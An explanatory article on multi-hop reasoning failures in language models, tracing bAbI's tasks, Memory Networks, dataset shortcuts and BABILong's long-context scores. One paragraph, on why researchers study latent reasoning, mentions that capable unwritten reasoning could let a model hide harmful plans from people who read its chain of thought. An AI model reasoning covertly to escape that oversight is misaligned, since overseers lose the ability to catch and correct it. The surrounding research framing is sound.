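# Multi-hop reasoning failures in language models, from bAbI to BABILong

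## What is a multi-hop question, and what does a test of it measure?

A multi-hop question can be answered only by combining two or more separate facts. Suppose a text states that John is in the playground and that John picked up the football. "Where is the football?" is a multi-hop question because neither sentence alone gives the football's location. People combine such facts without noticing, but language models can fail to do so even when the whole text is a few sentences long.

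The football example comes from bAbI, a set of twenty small question-answering tasks. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) published it in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* to expose what learning systems of the time could not do. BABILong (2024) hides the same short stories in books, and tests from 2025 and 2026 replace the stories with a few sentences about birth years. Researchers measure the difficulty of all these questions in hops. Each hop is one fact lookup, so *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's hop count as the number of facts a model has to combine.

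### A two-hop question worked by hand

The birth-year test makes a good first example because it has so few parts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, gave it to 64 language models trained from scratch for the purpose. The input states three birth years, links three new people to the first three, and then breaks off in the middle of a sentence that the model has to complete. With invented names it looks like this:

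- Ann was born in the year of 1987.
- Carl was born in the year of 1962.
- Dora was born in the year of 2003.
- Bob was born in the same year as Ann.
- Eve was born in the same year as Dora.
- Frank was born in the same year as Carl.
- Bob was born in the year of

The answer is 1987. The first hop uses the fourth sentence to get from Bob to Ann, and the second uses the first sentence to get from Ann to 1987. Ann is the bridge entity, the intermediate person who links the two lookups, and her name does not appear in the final line. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) used the term in *HotpotQA*, a collection of about 113,000 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. One example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

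The two sentences that lead to the answer are the supporting facts. The other four are distractor facts, which have the same form but aren't needed to answer the question, and a model can easily mistake one for a supporting fact. The distractors matter because without them the input would contain only Ann's birth year and Bob's link to her, and a model could print the only year there without making either hop.

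Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that many HotpotQA questions can be answered without multi-hop reasoning. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. A reader can answer it without looking up the reserve, because only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal. Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions of this type, in which one lookup leads to the next, and judged that only 27 needed both lookups. Another 35 did not because the distractors, the irrelevant paragraphs supplied with each question, were too easy to rule out. A model that read each paragraph in isolation, and so could not combine information from two of them, scored 67 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. The best systems at the time scored about 70.

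Whether a question is multi-hop depends on the text around it as much as on its wording. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models able to chain two premises tend to guess at random when distracting premises are added. In the birth-year test, every sentence is about a person and a year, and all three years are equally plausible.

### Chance level

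A model that picks one of the three stated years at random is right 33.3% of the time. This is the chance level, the accuracy that guessing among the plausible answers would give. It is 50% with two stated years and 20% with five, as in Allen-Zhu's one-hop version of the test, which states the birth years of five people and asks for one of them.

A model that scores at chance, 33.3%, can still do part of the task. Allen-Zhu draws the years from 1950 to 2009, so a model that guessed a year in that range at random would be right about 1.7% of the time. A model at 33.3% has in effect narrowed the answer to the years in the input but failed to choose between them. A model that always gave the last stated year would also score 33.3%, because the pairing of people is random.

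Scores above chance also need to be corrected for guessing. If a model solves a fraction *p* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/3, so an accuracy of 50% corresponds to solving only a quarter of the questions. Small margins above chance mean little, since each of Allen-Zhu's conditions uses 1,000 questions and a pure guesser would score between about 30% and 36% in 95 runs out of 100.

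Chance accuracy is harder to define for stories. A typical bAbI task has six locations, so random guessing among them scores 16.7%, but a model that guesses only among the locations a story mentions will usually do better.

### How a model takes in the question

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, and the seven sentences of a birth-year question come to about 100 tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can draw on at one time. Anthropic compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text used in training. Allen-Zhu trained the Transformers in the study on windows of 4,096 tokens, so the question easily fits and lack of room cannot explain a wrong answer.

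Most current language models are Transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with all the tokens before it and mixes in information from those that seem relevant. Every earlier token stays available, but the computation per token increases as the text grows. Linear models such as Mamba2 avoid this increase by reading the text into a recurrent state of fixed size, which they update token by token.

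This difference matters in the example because the line about Bob comes last. By then, a linear model has already compressed all six statements into its state, without any cue in the text that Bob's would matter, while a Transformer can still look back at each one.

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, until it can follow instructions and hold a conversation. A base model has gone through only pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then post-trained them into one version that writes out long reasoning and another that answers briefly. The phases are not fully separate, since the Olmo team also included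 instruction data and reasoning traces in a late stage of base-model training.

A base model continues text and is not inherently good at answering questions, so an unfinished sentence is a fairer prompt than a direct question. Allen-Zhu tests base models to see what pretraining alone has taught them and to keep differences in post-training out of the comparison. The scores therefore describe models before post-training and may not apply to a finished assistant.

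### Written and latent reasoning

A model can answer a two-hop question by chain of thought, writing out the intermediate step, or by latent reasoning, giving the answer without writing that step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates both with invented characters. Russ is married to Hay, and Hay comes from a city called Showing. When asked to work out step by step where Russ's spouse was born, a model first writes that Russ is married to Hay and then gives Hay's birthplace. When asked to answer directly, it has to produce "Showing" without first writing that Russ is married to Hay.

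Once a model has written the word "Hay", that word becomes part of the input, and only a single lookup remains. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, notes that a chain of thought reduces a question with any number of hops to a series of one-hop lookups. In the birth-year example, a model could split the hard question into two easy ones by first writing down who shares Bob's birth year. Without that step, it has to identify Ann and look up her birth year, 1987, within its layers before it outputs the first token of the answer.

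A test that allows written steps and a test that forbids them measure different abilities, and a model can pass one and fail the other. Many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, so tests that forbid written steps understate what those assistants can do in ordinary use.

Researchers still study latent reasoning, which a model does without writing out its steps, for different reasons. Allen-Zhu is interested in model design and argues that latent and written reasoning multiply. A model that takes four internal steps for each of eight written steps takes 32 steps in all, and he argues that only the internal four reflect the architecture. Balesni and colleagues are interested in oversight. If models had to write down their reasoning to do anything complicated, people could read it and catch harmful plans, so capable latent reasoning would weaken that safeguard.

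### Facts in the input and facts in the weights

The facts needed to answer a multi-hop question can also be either in the prompt or in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that store what it has learned. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The prompt doesn't name the singer, so the model has to recall from its weights that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and then that his mother is Lula. If the prompt stated both facts first, the model wouldn't need to recall either.

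The logical form is the same whether the facts are in the prompt or in the model's memory. Call the starting point *e*₁ (the song), the first relation *r*₁ (singer of) and the second relation *r*₂ (mother of). The bridge entity is *e*₂ = *r*₁(*e*₁), Stevie Wonder, and the answer is *r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)), Lula. Models nonetheless do much better when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among sixteen decoy chains, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. When they had to rely on memory, they answered 37% to 64% correctly, even though the test included only chains whose individual facts the model could recall.

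Balesni and colleagues found a sharper version of the same gap. They trained models further on separately stated facts about invented couples and their birthplaces. The models learned each fact but scored at chance level when they had to combine two of them without writing out the steps. They could combine new facts when both appeared in the same prompt. The order of the layers may explain part of the failure with memorized facts, because a model that finds the spouse in a late layer has already passed the earlier layer that holds the birthplace. Layer order can't be the whole explanation, though, because one model still failed after Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order.

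Another problem with tests of memory is that the answer to the whole two-hop question may have appeared in the model's training text, in which case a correct reply shows recall rather than reasoning. Invented facts remove that possibility. bAbI, BABILong and the birth-year questions also avoid it because they put the needed facts in the input.

### Why researchers invent the stories

bAbI's stories come from a program that works like an old text adventure game. Its commands are as bare as "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". The program keeps track of where everyone and everything is, turns the commands into sentences, swaps in synonyms such as "grabbed" for "picked up", and reads the correct answer off its own records. Nobody has to label anything, and the supply of new examples is practically unlimited, so a model cannot have memorised them. Weston and colleagues modelled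 the tasks on software testing, with each one checking a single skill as simply as possible, so that a failure would point to something in particular.

Invented text also lets researchers change one thing at a time. They can add a hop, distractor facts, or more background text (unrelated prose such as book or Wikipedia passages) and see which change lowers accuracy. Human-written collections like HotpotQA have richer language but give researchers much less control, as the nature-reserve question shows.

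The drawback is that bAbI's language is artificial, with a vocabulary of about 150 words and short sentences with little nesting. A model that succeeds on such text may not succeed on ordinary prose. Failure can also be misleading. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model may fail because the setup is unlike anything in its training.

Allen-Zhu tried to reduce that second danger by choosing birth years, because sentences about them are common in Wikipedia biographies. Replacing the years with cities or college names, rewording the question, and adding three worked examples to the prompt all left two-hop accuracy close to guessing. The most useful safeguard is the one-hop version, which has the same kind of statements and the same unfinished last line but needs only one lookup. Every model in the study answered at least 99% of those questions correctly when there was no background text. A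 model that does this and then guesses on the two-hop version can read the sentences and find a stated year, but it either cannot get from Bob to Ann or cannot use that step once it has made it.

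## What did bAbI test, and what did solving it show?

Weston and colleagues designed bAbI as a test of learning. Each of its twenty tasks has its own training questions, from which a system must learn to answer new questions of the same kind. In 2015 a standard neural network failed all twenty tasks. A year later a purpose-built network passed them all, and several others followed. Later experiments showed that the high scores were partly due to regularities in the data, and that a system with near-perfect scores could fail when one question combined two skills it had learned separately.

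### How the simulator writes a story

The program behind bAbI tracks where everyone and everything is, whether people are hungry, how big objects are and which places are next to each other. People act through ten commands, such as "go", "get", "drop" and "give". Fixed constraints block impossible actions, such as dropping an object one doesn't hold or taking one that somebody else has. Within those limits, people act at random unless the researchers add a rule such as "hungry people look for food".

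Each task uses only the commands it needs, so task 1 uses only "go", and task 2 adds "get" and "drop". A task typically has four people, six places and three objects. The program records which statements determine each answer, so every training question comes with its supporting facts marked. Researchers can choose whether to show those marks to the system.

Weston and colleagues released the tasks in plain English, in Hindi, and in shuffled English that no person can read. A system that learns only from the examples should score about the same on all three versions, while one that relies on outside knowledge of English should score higher on the plain English version.

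### The twenty tasks

The first three tasks differ in how many supporting facts a question needs. These short stories follow bAbI's format:

| Task | Story | Question and answer | Supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) Mary went to the garden. (b) John moved to the office. (c) Mary travelled to the kitchen. | Where is Mary? Kitchen | c |
| 2 | (a) Daniel took the milk. (b) Sandra moved to the office. (c) Daniel went to the bathroom. | Where is the milk? Bathroom | a, c |
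| 3 | (a) Sandra got the apple. (b) Sandra went to the bedroom. (c) John travelled to the garden. (d) Sandra moved to the hallway. | Where was the apple before the hallway? Bedroom | a, b, d |

Order matters in all three tasks. In the task 1 story, sentence (a) is about Mary but is out of date. In task 3, a model has to find out who held the apple and then put that person's movements in sequence.

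The real stories are longer, and their length rises with the number of hops. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 6 sentences per story in task 1, 15.5 in task 2 and 51.9 in task 3. A fall in accuracy from task 1 to task 3 may therefore come from the extra hops, the extra distractor facts, or both.

Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, sorted the tasks by their underlying logic and found that many of the other seventeen are variations on the first three. Task 5 adds gifts, with questions about who gave what to whom. Tasks 6 to 9 use similar stories but require a yes or no, a count, a list, or an answer that depends on a negative statement such as "Fred is no longer in the office". Tasks 10 to 13 change the statements instead. A person may be "either" in one place or another, so the right answer is "maybe". Two people may move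 together, and pronouns may replace names, though a pronoun always refers back to the previous sentence.

Four tasks require chaining general facts. In task 15 (deduction), sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, so Gertrude is afraid of wolves. Task 16 (induction) requires inferring one swan's colour from another swan that is white. Task 18 covers which objects fit inside others, and task 20 covers motives, such as going to the kitchen because of hunger. Tasks 4 and 14 need a little background knowledge, for instance that south is the opposite of north and that yesterday came before this morning.

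The last two are spatial. Task 17 asks about the relative positions of coloured shapes, and task 19, path finding, asks for a route between two rooms, with answers such as "west, north". Lee and colleagues argued that these two are harder because they mix independent relations. North and south form one chain, and east and west form another, whereas the other tasks need only one chain at a time.

### What a failure was supposed to mean

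Weston and colleagues called the tasks prerequisites for language understanding. Any adult can do them without special knowledge. They argued that a system that cannot learn one of the tasks will probably also fail on real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. They added that solving all twenty does not necessarily mean a system is close to full reasoning. They ruled out hand-written solutions because they wanted to know whether a system could discover the reasoning from examples.

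The argument depends on how well each task isolates its skill. A failure on task 3 is ambiguous because the task combines three hops with fifty sentences of text. A pass is informative only if there is no easier way to reach the answer, and this proved to be the design's greater weakness.

### How a Memory Network chains two facts

The strongest learner in the 2015 comparison was an extension of a design that Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, had published a few months earlier. A Memory Network stores each sentence of a story in its own slot, where it stays unchanged. To answer a question *x*, the network scores every stored sentence *m*ᵢ against the question and keeps the best match:

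*o*₁ = argmaxᵢ *s*(*x*, *m*ᵢ)

It then searches the slots again, this time scoring each sentence against the question and the first sentence together:

*o*₂ = argmaxᵢ *s*([*x*, *m*ₒ₁], *m*ᵢ)

The function *s* turns both texts into vectors and takes their dot product, and training adjusts the vectors. Finally, the network scores every word in its vocabulary against the question and the two sentences, and outputs the highest-scoring word.

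Suppose Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk there and goes to the bathroom. For "Where is the milk now?" the network's first search returns "Joe left the milk". The question does not mention Joe, the bridge entity, but the second search includes that sentence, so sentences about Joe now score well and the network returns "Joe travelled to the office". The network also has to skip the later sentence about the bathroom, and Weston, Chopra and Bordes gave it extra inputs that record which of two sentences came first.

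They trained it with the supporting facts marked. For each question, training pushed the score of the correct first sentence above every other sentence's by a fixed margin, then did the same for the second. On the hardest setting of an early simulated world, a network limited to one search answered 44.4% of questions correctly, a network with two searches answered 99.9%, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) answered 29.0%. LSTMs were the standard recurrent networks of the time and, like today's linear models, read a text into a state of fixed size.

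Two searches are not enough for task 3. In the apple story above, the network could retrieve the sentence in which Sandra gets the apple and the one in which she moves to the hallway, but it would have no search left for the bedroom. In 2015, Weston and colleagues let the network search up to ten times, stopping when a special "stop" entry in the memory scored highest. They also let it take account of word order and replaced the linear scoring function with a nonlinear one, which mattered for yes-or-no questions because the answer depends on the question and the supporting fact jointly.

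### The scores in 2015

Each task had 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, and a system passed at 95% accuracy. Weston and colleagues described both the pass mark and the training set size as arbitrary. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | Supporting facts marked in training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 19 (path finding) | Mean of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
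| Word-sequence classifier | No | 36 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 34 |
| LSTM | No | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 49 |
| Classifier with outside language tools | Yes | 99 | 74 | 17 | 49 | 79 |
| Original Memory Network | Yes | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| Extended Memory Network | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 36 | 93 |

The original Memory Network scored 20% on task 3, which takes three hops. That is hardly better than guessing among six places. The LSTM was also near chance on two and three hops. Allowing a variable number of searches, without the other two changes, raised the Memory Network's score on task 3 to 100%. The stories were just as long as before, so the limit on hops must have caused the failure.

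The comparison with the LSTM is less fair, because the LSTM learned from answers alone, without marked supporting facts. Weston and colleagues conceded that marked facts are far more help than a learner can usually expect. Even with that help, the extended network failed four tasks. Counting needed 10,000 training questions to reach the pass mark, and lists needed 5,000. Positional reasoning and path finding stayed below it even with 10,000, and the researchers suspected that these tasks need a general search procedure, which none of their systems had.

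### Passing all twenty tasks

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, did away with the marked facts. A Memory Network's choice of one best sentence is all or nothing, which stops the error in the final answer from flowing back through the network to correct that choice. Their version spreads its choice over all the sentences. It compares the question vector *u* with each sentence vector *m*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

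*p*ᵢ = softmax(*u* · *m*ᵢ)

The hop returns a weighted sum, *o* = Σ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is a second vector for the same sentence. Adding *o* to *u* gives the query for the next hop. Every step is differentiable, so the network can learn from answers alone. In one story about milk, it found the supporting facts without being shown them. Its first two hops put 88% and then 100% of their weight on the sentence in which John takes the milk, and the third put all its weight on his move to the hallway.

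The number of hops mattered here too. With 10,000 training questions per task, a one-hop version got 62.0% of task 2 questions wrong and a two-hop version 1.3%. On task 3, the error fell from 80.0% with one hop to 15.8% with two and 14.0% with three. A second hop probably helped on task 3 because a weighted sum can draw on several sentences at once. With the extra data, the LSTM answered every task 1 question correctly but stayed at chance level on tasks 2 and 3, with 18% and 17% accuracy.

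Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, were the first to pass all twenty tasks. Their network has about twenty memory slots, each able to track one person or object, and it updates them as it reads. After "Mary picked up the ball", the slot for the ball records that Mary has it. When the network then reads "Mary went to the garden", that slot matches the sentence because it now contains Mary, so the network can update the ball's location although the sentence doesn't mention a ball. It combines the two facts before it sees a question. In a variant whose slots were tied to particular words, Henaff and colleagues found the correct place already stored in the object's slot after a task 2 story.

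Other models soon reached similar scores, including the Universal Transformer (2018), which applies the same layer repeatedly, and MEMO (2020), which uses attention-based memory.

| System | Training questions per task | Mean error | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1,000 | 51.3% | 20 |
| LSTM | 10,000 | 36.4% | 16 |
| End-to-End Memory Network | 1,000 | 12.4% | 11 |
| End-to-End Memory Network | 10,000 | 4.2% | 3 |
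| Recurrent Entity Network | 1,000 | 29.6% | 15 |
| Recurrent Entity Network | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Universal Transformer | 10,000 | 0.29% | 0 |
| MEMO | 10,000 | 0.21% | 0 |

These passes used ten times the training data of the original design. Weston and colleagues wanted models to solve the tasks after training on answers alone, with 1,000 questions or fewer, and Henaff and colleagues said this remained an open problem. With 1,000 questions, their network got 56.4% of task 2 wrong and did worse overall than the older End-to-End Memory Network.

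Researchers also tended to report their best run. Henaff and colleagues trained ten copies per task and kept the one that did best on held-out questions. Results could vary widely between runs. A rival system, the Differentiable Neural Computer, had an error of 0.4% on task 2 in its best run and 39.2% on average over twenty. Later networks were more consistent. The network in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018) had a mean error of 0.17% in its best run and 1.12% on average, though its error on path finding still averaged 12.6%. The STM network in *Self-Attentive Associative Memory* (2020) passed all twenty tasks in nine runs out of ten.

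Task 3 remained difficult for some designs. The network in *Attentive Memory Networks* (2017) passed eighteen tasks but failed Task 3, whose stories can exceed 100 sentences, because its attention was spread too thinly over them. An ordinary Transformer trained from scratch on bAbI did poorly across the tasks, with an error of 22.1% in a comparison reported in *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023).

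### Shortcuts in the data

One line of criticism is that bAbI's language is so simple that reading it takes almost no skill. Lee and colleagues showed this by solving the tasks largely by hand. The vocabulary is tiny and the grammar unambiguous, so a standard parser (a program that works out sentence structure) read every statement correctly. They then gave each person, object and place a vector of length 1 and stored each statement as a matrix. "Mary got the football" becomes *fm*ᵀ and "Mary travelled to the garden" becomes *mg*ᵀ. Multiplying the two matrices chains the facts:

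(*fm*ᵀ)(*mg*ᵀ) = *f*(*m*ᵀ*m*)*g*ᵀ = *fg*ᵀ

The factor *m*ᵀ*m* equals 1, and the remaining factors place the football in the garden. If the second sentence had been about John, the middle factor would have been close to zero. With rules of this kind they scored 100% on eighteen tasks and at least 99.5% on the other two. They traced the remaining errors to bAbI itself, which contains a few wrong answers in task 5 and some ambiguous evidence in task 16. This result does not undermine bAbI as a test of learning, because Weston and colleagues had excluded hand-written solutions from the start, but it does show that little of the difficulty lies in the language.

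Fixed patterns in the stories are a more serious problem, because a trained system can exploit them. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained a type of Memory Network on stories whose questions they had swapped at random, so that the question gave no information about the answer. The network still scored above 50% on fourteen of the twenty tasks. On task 2 it reached 86%, against 100% with the proper questions. Some stories make the question predictable. In a task 2 example that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the football is the only object and all three questions are about it. On task 18, a network given the question with a random story scored 91%, two points below the score with the right story.

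On task 2, a network without the right question therefore scored far above chance and only nine points below the 95% pass mark. The task 3 result is harder to interpret. The network scored 60% without the right question and 39% with it, which suggests that the version given the right question trained badly. But 60% is far too high for a task that is supposed to need three facts.

### What happened when the skills were mixed

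Weston and colleagues had hoped that researchers would keep adding harder tasks as systems improved. This mostly did not happen, partly because each original task had its own hard-coded script. Tamari and colleagues rebuilt the generator so that a settings file controls a story's length, events and question types. They used it to test whether systems could combine skills learned on separate tasks. For example, a system might learn to track objects in task 2 and resolve pronouns in task 11, then be tested on a story in which someone takes the milk and "he" goes to the garden.

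They trained systems on the original data for two, seven or twelve tasks, then tested them on the original test questions and on new questions that mix the skills. They tested the Recurrent Entity Network, STM and T5, a general-purpose Transformer that Google had pretrained on a large body of ordinary text. Each cell gives accuracy on the original questions, then on the mixed ones.

| Tasks in training | Recurrent Entity Network | STM | T5 |
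|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0%, then 72.0% | 99.9%, then 67.6% | 99.9%, then 98.1% |
| 7 | 96.8%, then 22.2% | 99.4%, then 26.7% | 99.8%, then 62.7% |
| 12 | 96.2%, then 32.0% | 99.3%, then 35.7% | 99.5%, then 67.4% |

These systems scored about the same on the original questions but differed by more than thirty points on the mixed ones. Pretraining on ordinary text helped far more than an architecture designed for bAbI. Some of the drop in scores may come from longer chains as well as new combinations, since questions in the twelve-task mix need 3.7 supporting facts on average and none of the original twelve tasks averages more than three. Gaps in the training data also contributed. Two of the twelve tasks include gifts, but neither has a question about where the giver and receiver are, so a system never learns from them that the two must be in the same place.

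Tamari and colleagues tried to fill such gaps. Adding extra questions to the original stories more than tripled the training data, to about 369,000 examples, but raised T5's twelve-task score only to 72.2%. About 25,000 examples with more varied structure raised it to 84.8%, so variety mattered much more than volume. T5 was then almost perfect on questions with one supporting fact (99.0%) but weaker on those with three or more (81.2%). It was also inconsistent, doing well when asked where a person was but much worse when asked to confirm the same thing with a yes or no.

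### bAbI and ordinary text

Weston and colleagues wrote that the tasks should complement real data, not replace it, and that a method that works on all twenty should also be useful on real text. Henaff and colleagues checked this for their own network with the Children's Book Test, in which a system reads twenty sentences from a children's book and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a name, the full network got 48.4% right and a simplified version got 61.6%. The best system they listed, which could look back at the passage after seeing the question, got 73.2%.

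Tamari and colleagues compared how twenty models ranked on bAbI with how they ranked on SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages. For the seven original tasks, the correlation was between −0.40 and 0.08, so a good bAbI score barely predicted performance on SQuAD. For the mixed questions built from those seven tasks, it was 0.92. The mixed questions use the same artificial vocabulary and small world, so the simple language cannot be the main reason that the original scores predicted SQuAD performance so poorly.

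## How does BABILong hide the same stories in books, and what did models score?

The systems that passed bAbI in 2016 had learned each task from thousands of examples. By 2024, researchers could put the same questions to general-purpose language models without that training. Developers offered context windows of 128,000 tokens and more, but common benchmarks for long texts stopped at about 40,000. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters bAbI stories through old books and asks the original questions. Most of the models tested could find one fact in a few thousand tokens of book text. No model reached 85% on two-fact questions once any book text was added, and the best scores on three-fact questions were below 80% even without it.

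Before BABILong, the usual check was a needle test, which hides a sentence containing a "magic number" in a set of essays and asks the model for the number. New models often got perfect scores, so the test could no longer be used to distinguish between them. Kuratov, Bulatov and Khamadeev add in *A new benchmark will test the ability of large language models* that many developers had put similar tasks into their training data. A needle test also requires only one lookup, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model can combine facts.

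### From a short story to a book-length input

The construction has four steps.

1. Take a story and its question from bAbI's test set, including all the distractor facts.
2. Take text from PG19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books published before 1919, and split it into sentences.
3. Add book sentences in their natural order until the text reaches the target length, and insert the story's sentences at random points between them. The story keeps its own order.
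4. Put the original question before or after the text. The answer is the one that came with the bAbI story.

Here is a three-fact question in this format. The book sentences are invented, and the bAbI sentences are in italics.

> The rain had not stopped since morning, and the road was deep in mud. *Sandra travelled to the office.* Mr. Pell drew his chair nearer to the fire. *Sandra picked up the football there.* He had heard nothing from his brother since the spring, and his housekeeper thought this a bad sign. *Sandra journeyed to the garden.* The clock on the stairs struck nine. *Sandra journeyed to the bathroom.* Nobody spoke.
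>
> Where was the football before the bathroom?

The answer is the garden. Sandra picked up the football, carried it to the garden and then took it to the bathroom. The three sentences that describe this are the supporting facts, and the one about the office is a distractor fact. The 0K version of the question has only the four sentences in italics. The longest released version has 10 million tokens, about as much text as several dozen novels.

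Kuratov and colleagues released 100 questions per task at each of thirteen lengths for ten of the twenty bAbI tasks. They also released a larger set for QA1 to QA5, with 1,000 questions per task at lengths up to 128K. Anyone can generate longer versions with their code.

The book text can interfere with the story because Project Gutenberg books also mention people, kitchens and gardens, and Kuratov and colleagues did not remove these overlaps. In three of the five samples in their paper, the book passage is about landscape gardening and the right answer happens to be "garden".

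*In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, February 2024) introduced this construction shortly before the BABILong paper, mainly to show that a small model with a recurrent memory could handle 11 million tokens after training on the tasks. It also tested GPT-4-Turbo, with a 128K window. Given only the facts, GPT-4-Turbo answered almost every QA1, QA4 and QA5 question correctly and did worst on QA3. Its accuracy fell on all five tasks as the text got longer. Mistral-Medium showed a similar decline at lower accuracy. Each score comes from only 25 questions, so a model that scored 50% could easily have a true accuracy of 35% or 65%. The BABILong paper used 1,000 questions for lengths up to 32K and 100 for longer inputs, which narrows the margin of error to about 3 and 10 points respectively.

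### Prompts and scoring

The models in the main comparison had no training on the tasks, but the prompt explained the rules of the story world, for example that an object moves with the person carrying it. It also gave worked examples before the long text. There is a mistake in one of the QA3 examples, where the question is about where the football was before the bedroom, but the sample answer begins "Before the kitchen".

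The QA1 prompt also requires the model to reply with one fixed sentence, "The most recent location of 'person' is 'location'", and nothing after it. According to *Voltic* (2026), a paper on recurrent memory that reuses the benchmark, the official scorer converts the reply to lower case, discards everything after the first full stop and looks for the correct answer in what remains. A model that wrote "John left the apple. It is in the garden." would score zero, because the place comes in the second sentence. This method is easy to run and objective, but it penalizes a chain of thought written in ordinary sentences, so the 2024 scores mostly measure latent reasoning.

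### Scores on the facts alone

The 0K condition shows how hard the questions are without any book text. The table gives the range of story lengths and the median accuracy across the tested models.

| Task | Question | Facts in the story | Supporting facts | Median accuracy at 0K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | Where is a person? | 2 to 10 | 1 | 99% |
| QA2 | Where is an object? | 2 to 68 | 2 | 64% |
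| QA3 | Where was an object before? | 4 to 320 | 3 | 38% |
| QA4 | Which place lies in a given direction? | 2 | 1 | 55% |
| QA5 | Who gave what to whom? | 2 to 126 | 1 | 80% |

Finding a person's latest location was nearly trivial for these models, but half of them got more than a third of the two-fact questions wrong even with no irrelevant text to search. Input length can't explain these failures, so a model's score on a long BABILong input is hard to interpret without its 0K score.

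The 55% on QA4 looks odd, since those stories have only two sentences and the question needs one of them. A typical story states that the garden is south of the bathroom and the bedroom is north of the bathroom, then asks what is south of the bathroom. The question names one of the three rooms, so guessing between the other two gives 50%, and the median model did little better. The difficulty is in tracking the direction of a relation (is the garden south of the bathroom, or the bathroom south of the garden?) rather than in chaining facts.

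Kuratov and colleagues called accuracy above 85% satisfactory and below 30% a complete failure, but noted that other uses would need other thresholds. By this standard, 23 of the 34 language models were satisfactory on at least one of QA1, QA2 and QA3 at 0K. Larger models generally did better at 0K, though some lost this advantage as the text grew. Two fairly small linear models, RWKV and Mamba-2.8B, also did well on QA2 and QA3, so a fixed-size state did not prevent good scores on short stories.

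### What happened as the text grew

On QA1, most models stayed above 85% accuracy only up to about 4K tokens. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B did so up to 16K, and Qwen-2.5-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64K.

BABILong counts accuracy above 85% as satisfactory. On QA2, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro met that threshold with no added text (0K), and both fell below it once the facts were inside book text. On QA3, no model met it at any length.

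Several models had low average scores over QA1 to QA5 even at lengths within their advertised context windows. LongChat and LongAlpaca did poorly at 32K tokens, although their developers had trained them further on texts of that length. Yi-9B-200k, with a 200K window, scored under 30% from 64K onwards. At 128K, Jamba-v1 averaged 34%, Phi-3-medium 30% and Phi-3-mini less than 10%. An average near 30% may be little better than guessing, which gives about 17% on questions with six possible places and 50% on QA4.

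The newest models in the comparison did better. Llama-3.1-70B beat GPT-4 on the longer inputs, and Qwen-2.5 models beat Llama-3.1 models of similar size. Llama-3.1's developers lengthened its pretraining texts in six stages, from 8K to 128K tokens. This suggests that training on long text helped, although the older and newer models also differ in many other ways.

Google's safety filter blocked up to 14% of Gemini's QA1 requests as the inputs grew longer, and the main comparison leaves those questions out.

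Kuratov and colleagues also tried two remedies, retrieval and training small models on the tasks. Retrieval, in which a search program picks likely passages for the model to read, reached only about 60% on QA1 and failed badly on QA2 and QA3. The small trained models did very well. All these scores come from 2024 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BABILong* page, which holds released answers from 83 test subjects, now lists the benchmark as saturated.

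### What "10 to 20% of the context" means

BABILong's best-known result is that popular models "effectively utilize only 10-20% of the context". The percentage is the longest input on which a model still answers satisfactorily, divided by the context window its developer advertises. On QA1, GPT-4 answered satisfactorily up to 16K tokens of its 128K window, or 12.5%, and Qwen-2.5-70B did so up to 64K of its 128K, or 50%. The models' shares on QA1 ranged from 5% to 50%.

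The tests behind the figure vary the total length of the input and do not compare the beginning of a text with its end, so they don't show that models look only at the opening pages. Some of the original wording can give that impression. The February paper concludes that performance depends heavily on the first 25% of the input, and the later paper repeats the phrase with a range of 5 to 25%. But in a 16K input the facts can be anywhere, and the answer to a QA1 question depends on the person's most recent move, which often comes late. GPT-4 could not have scored above 85% on such inputs by reading only the first few pages.

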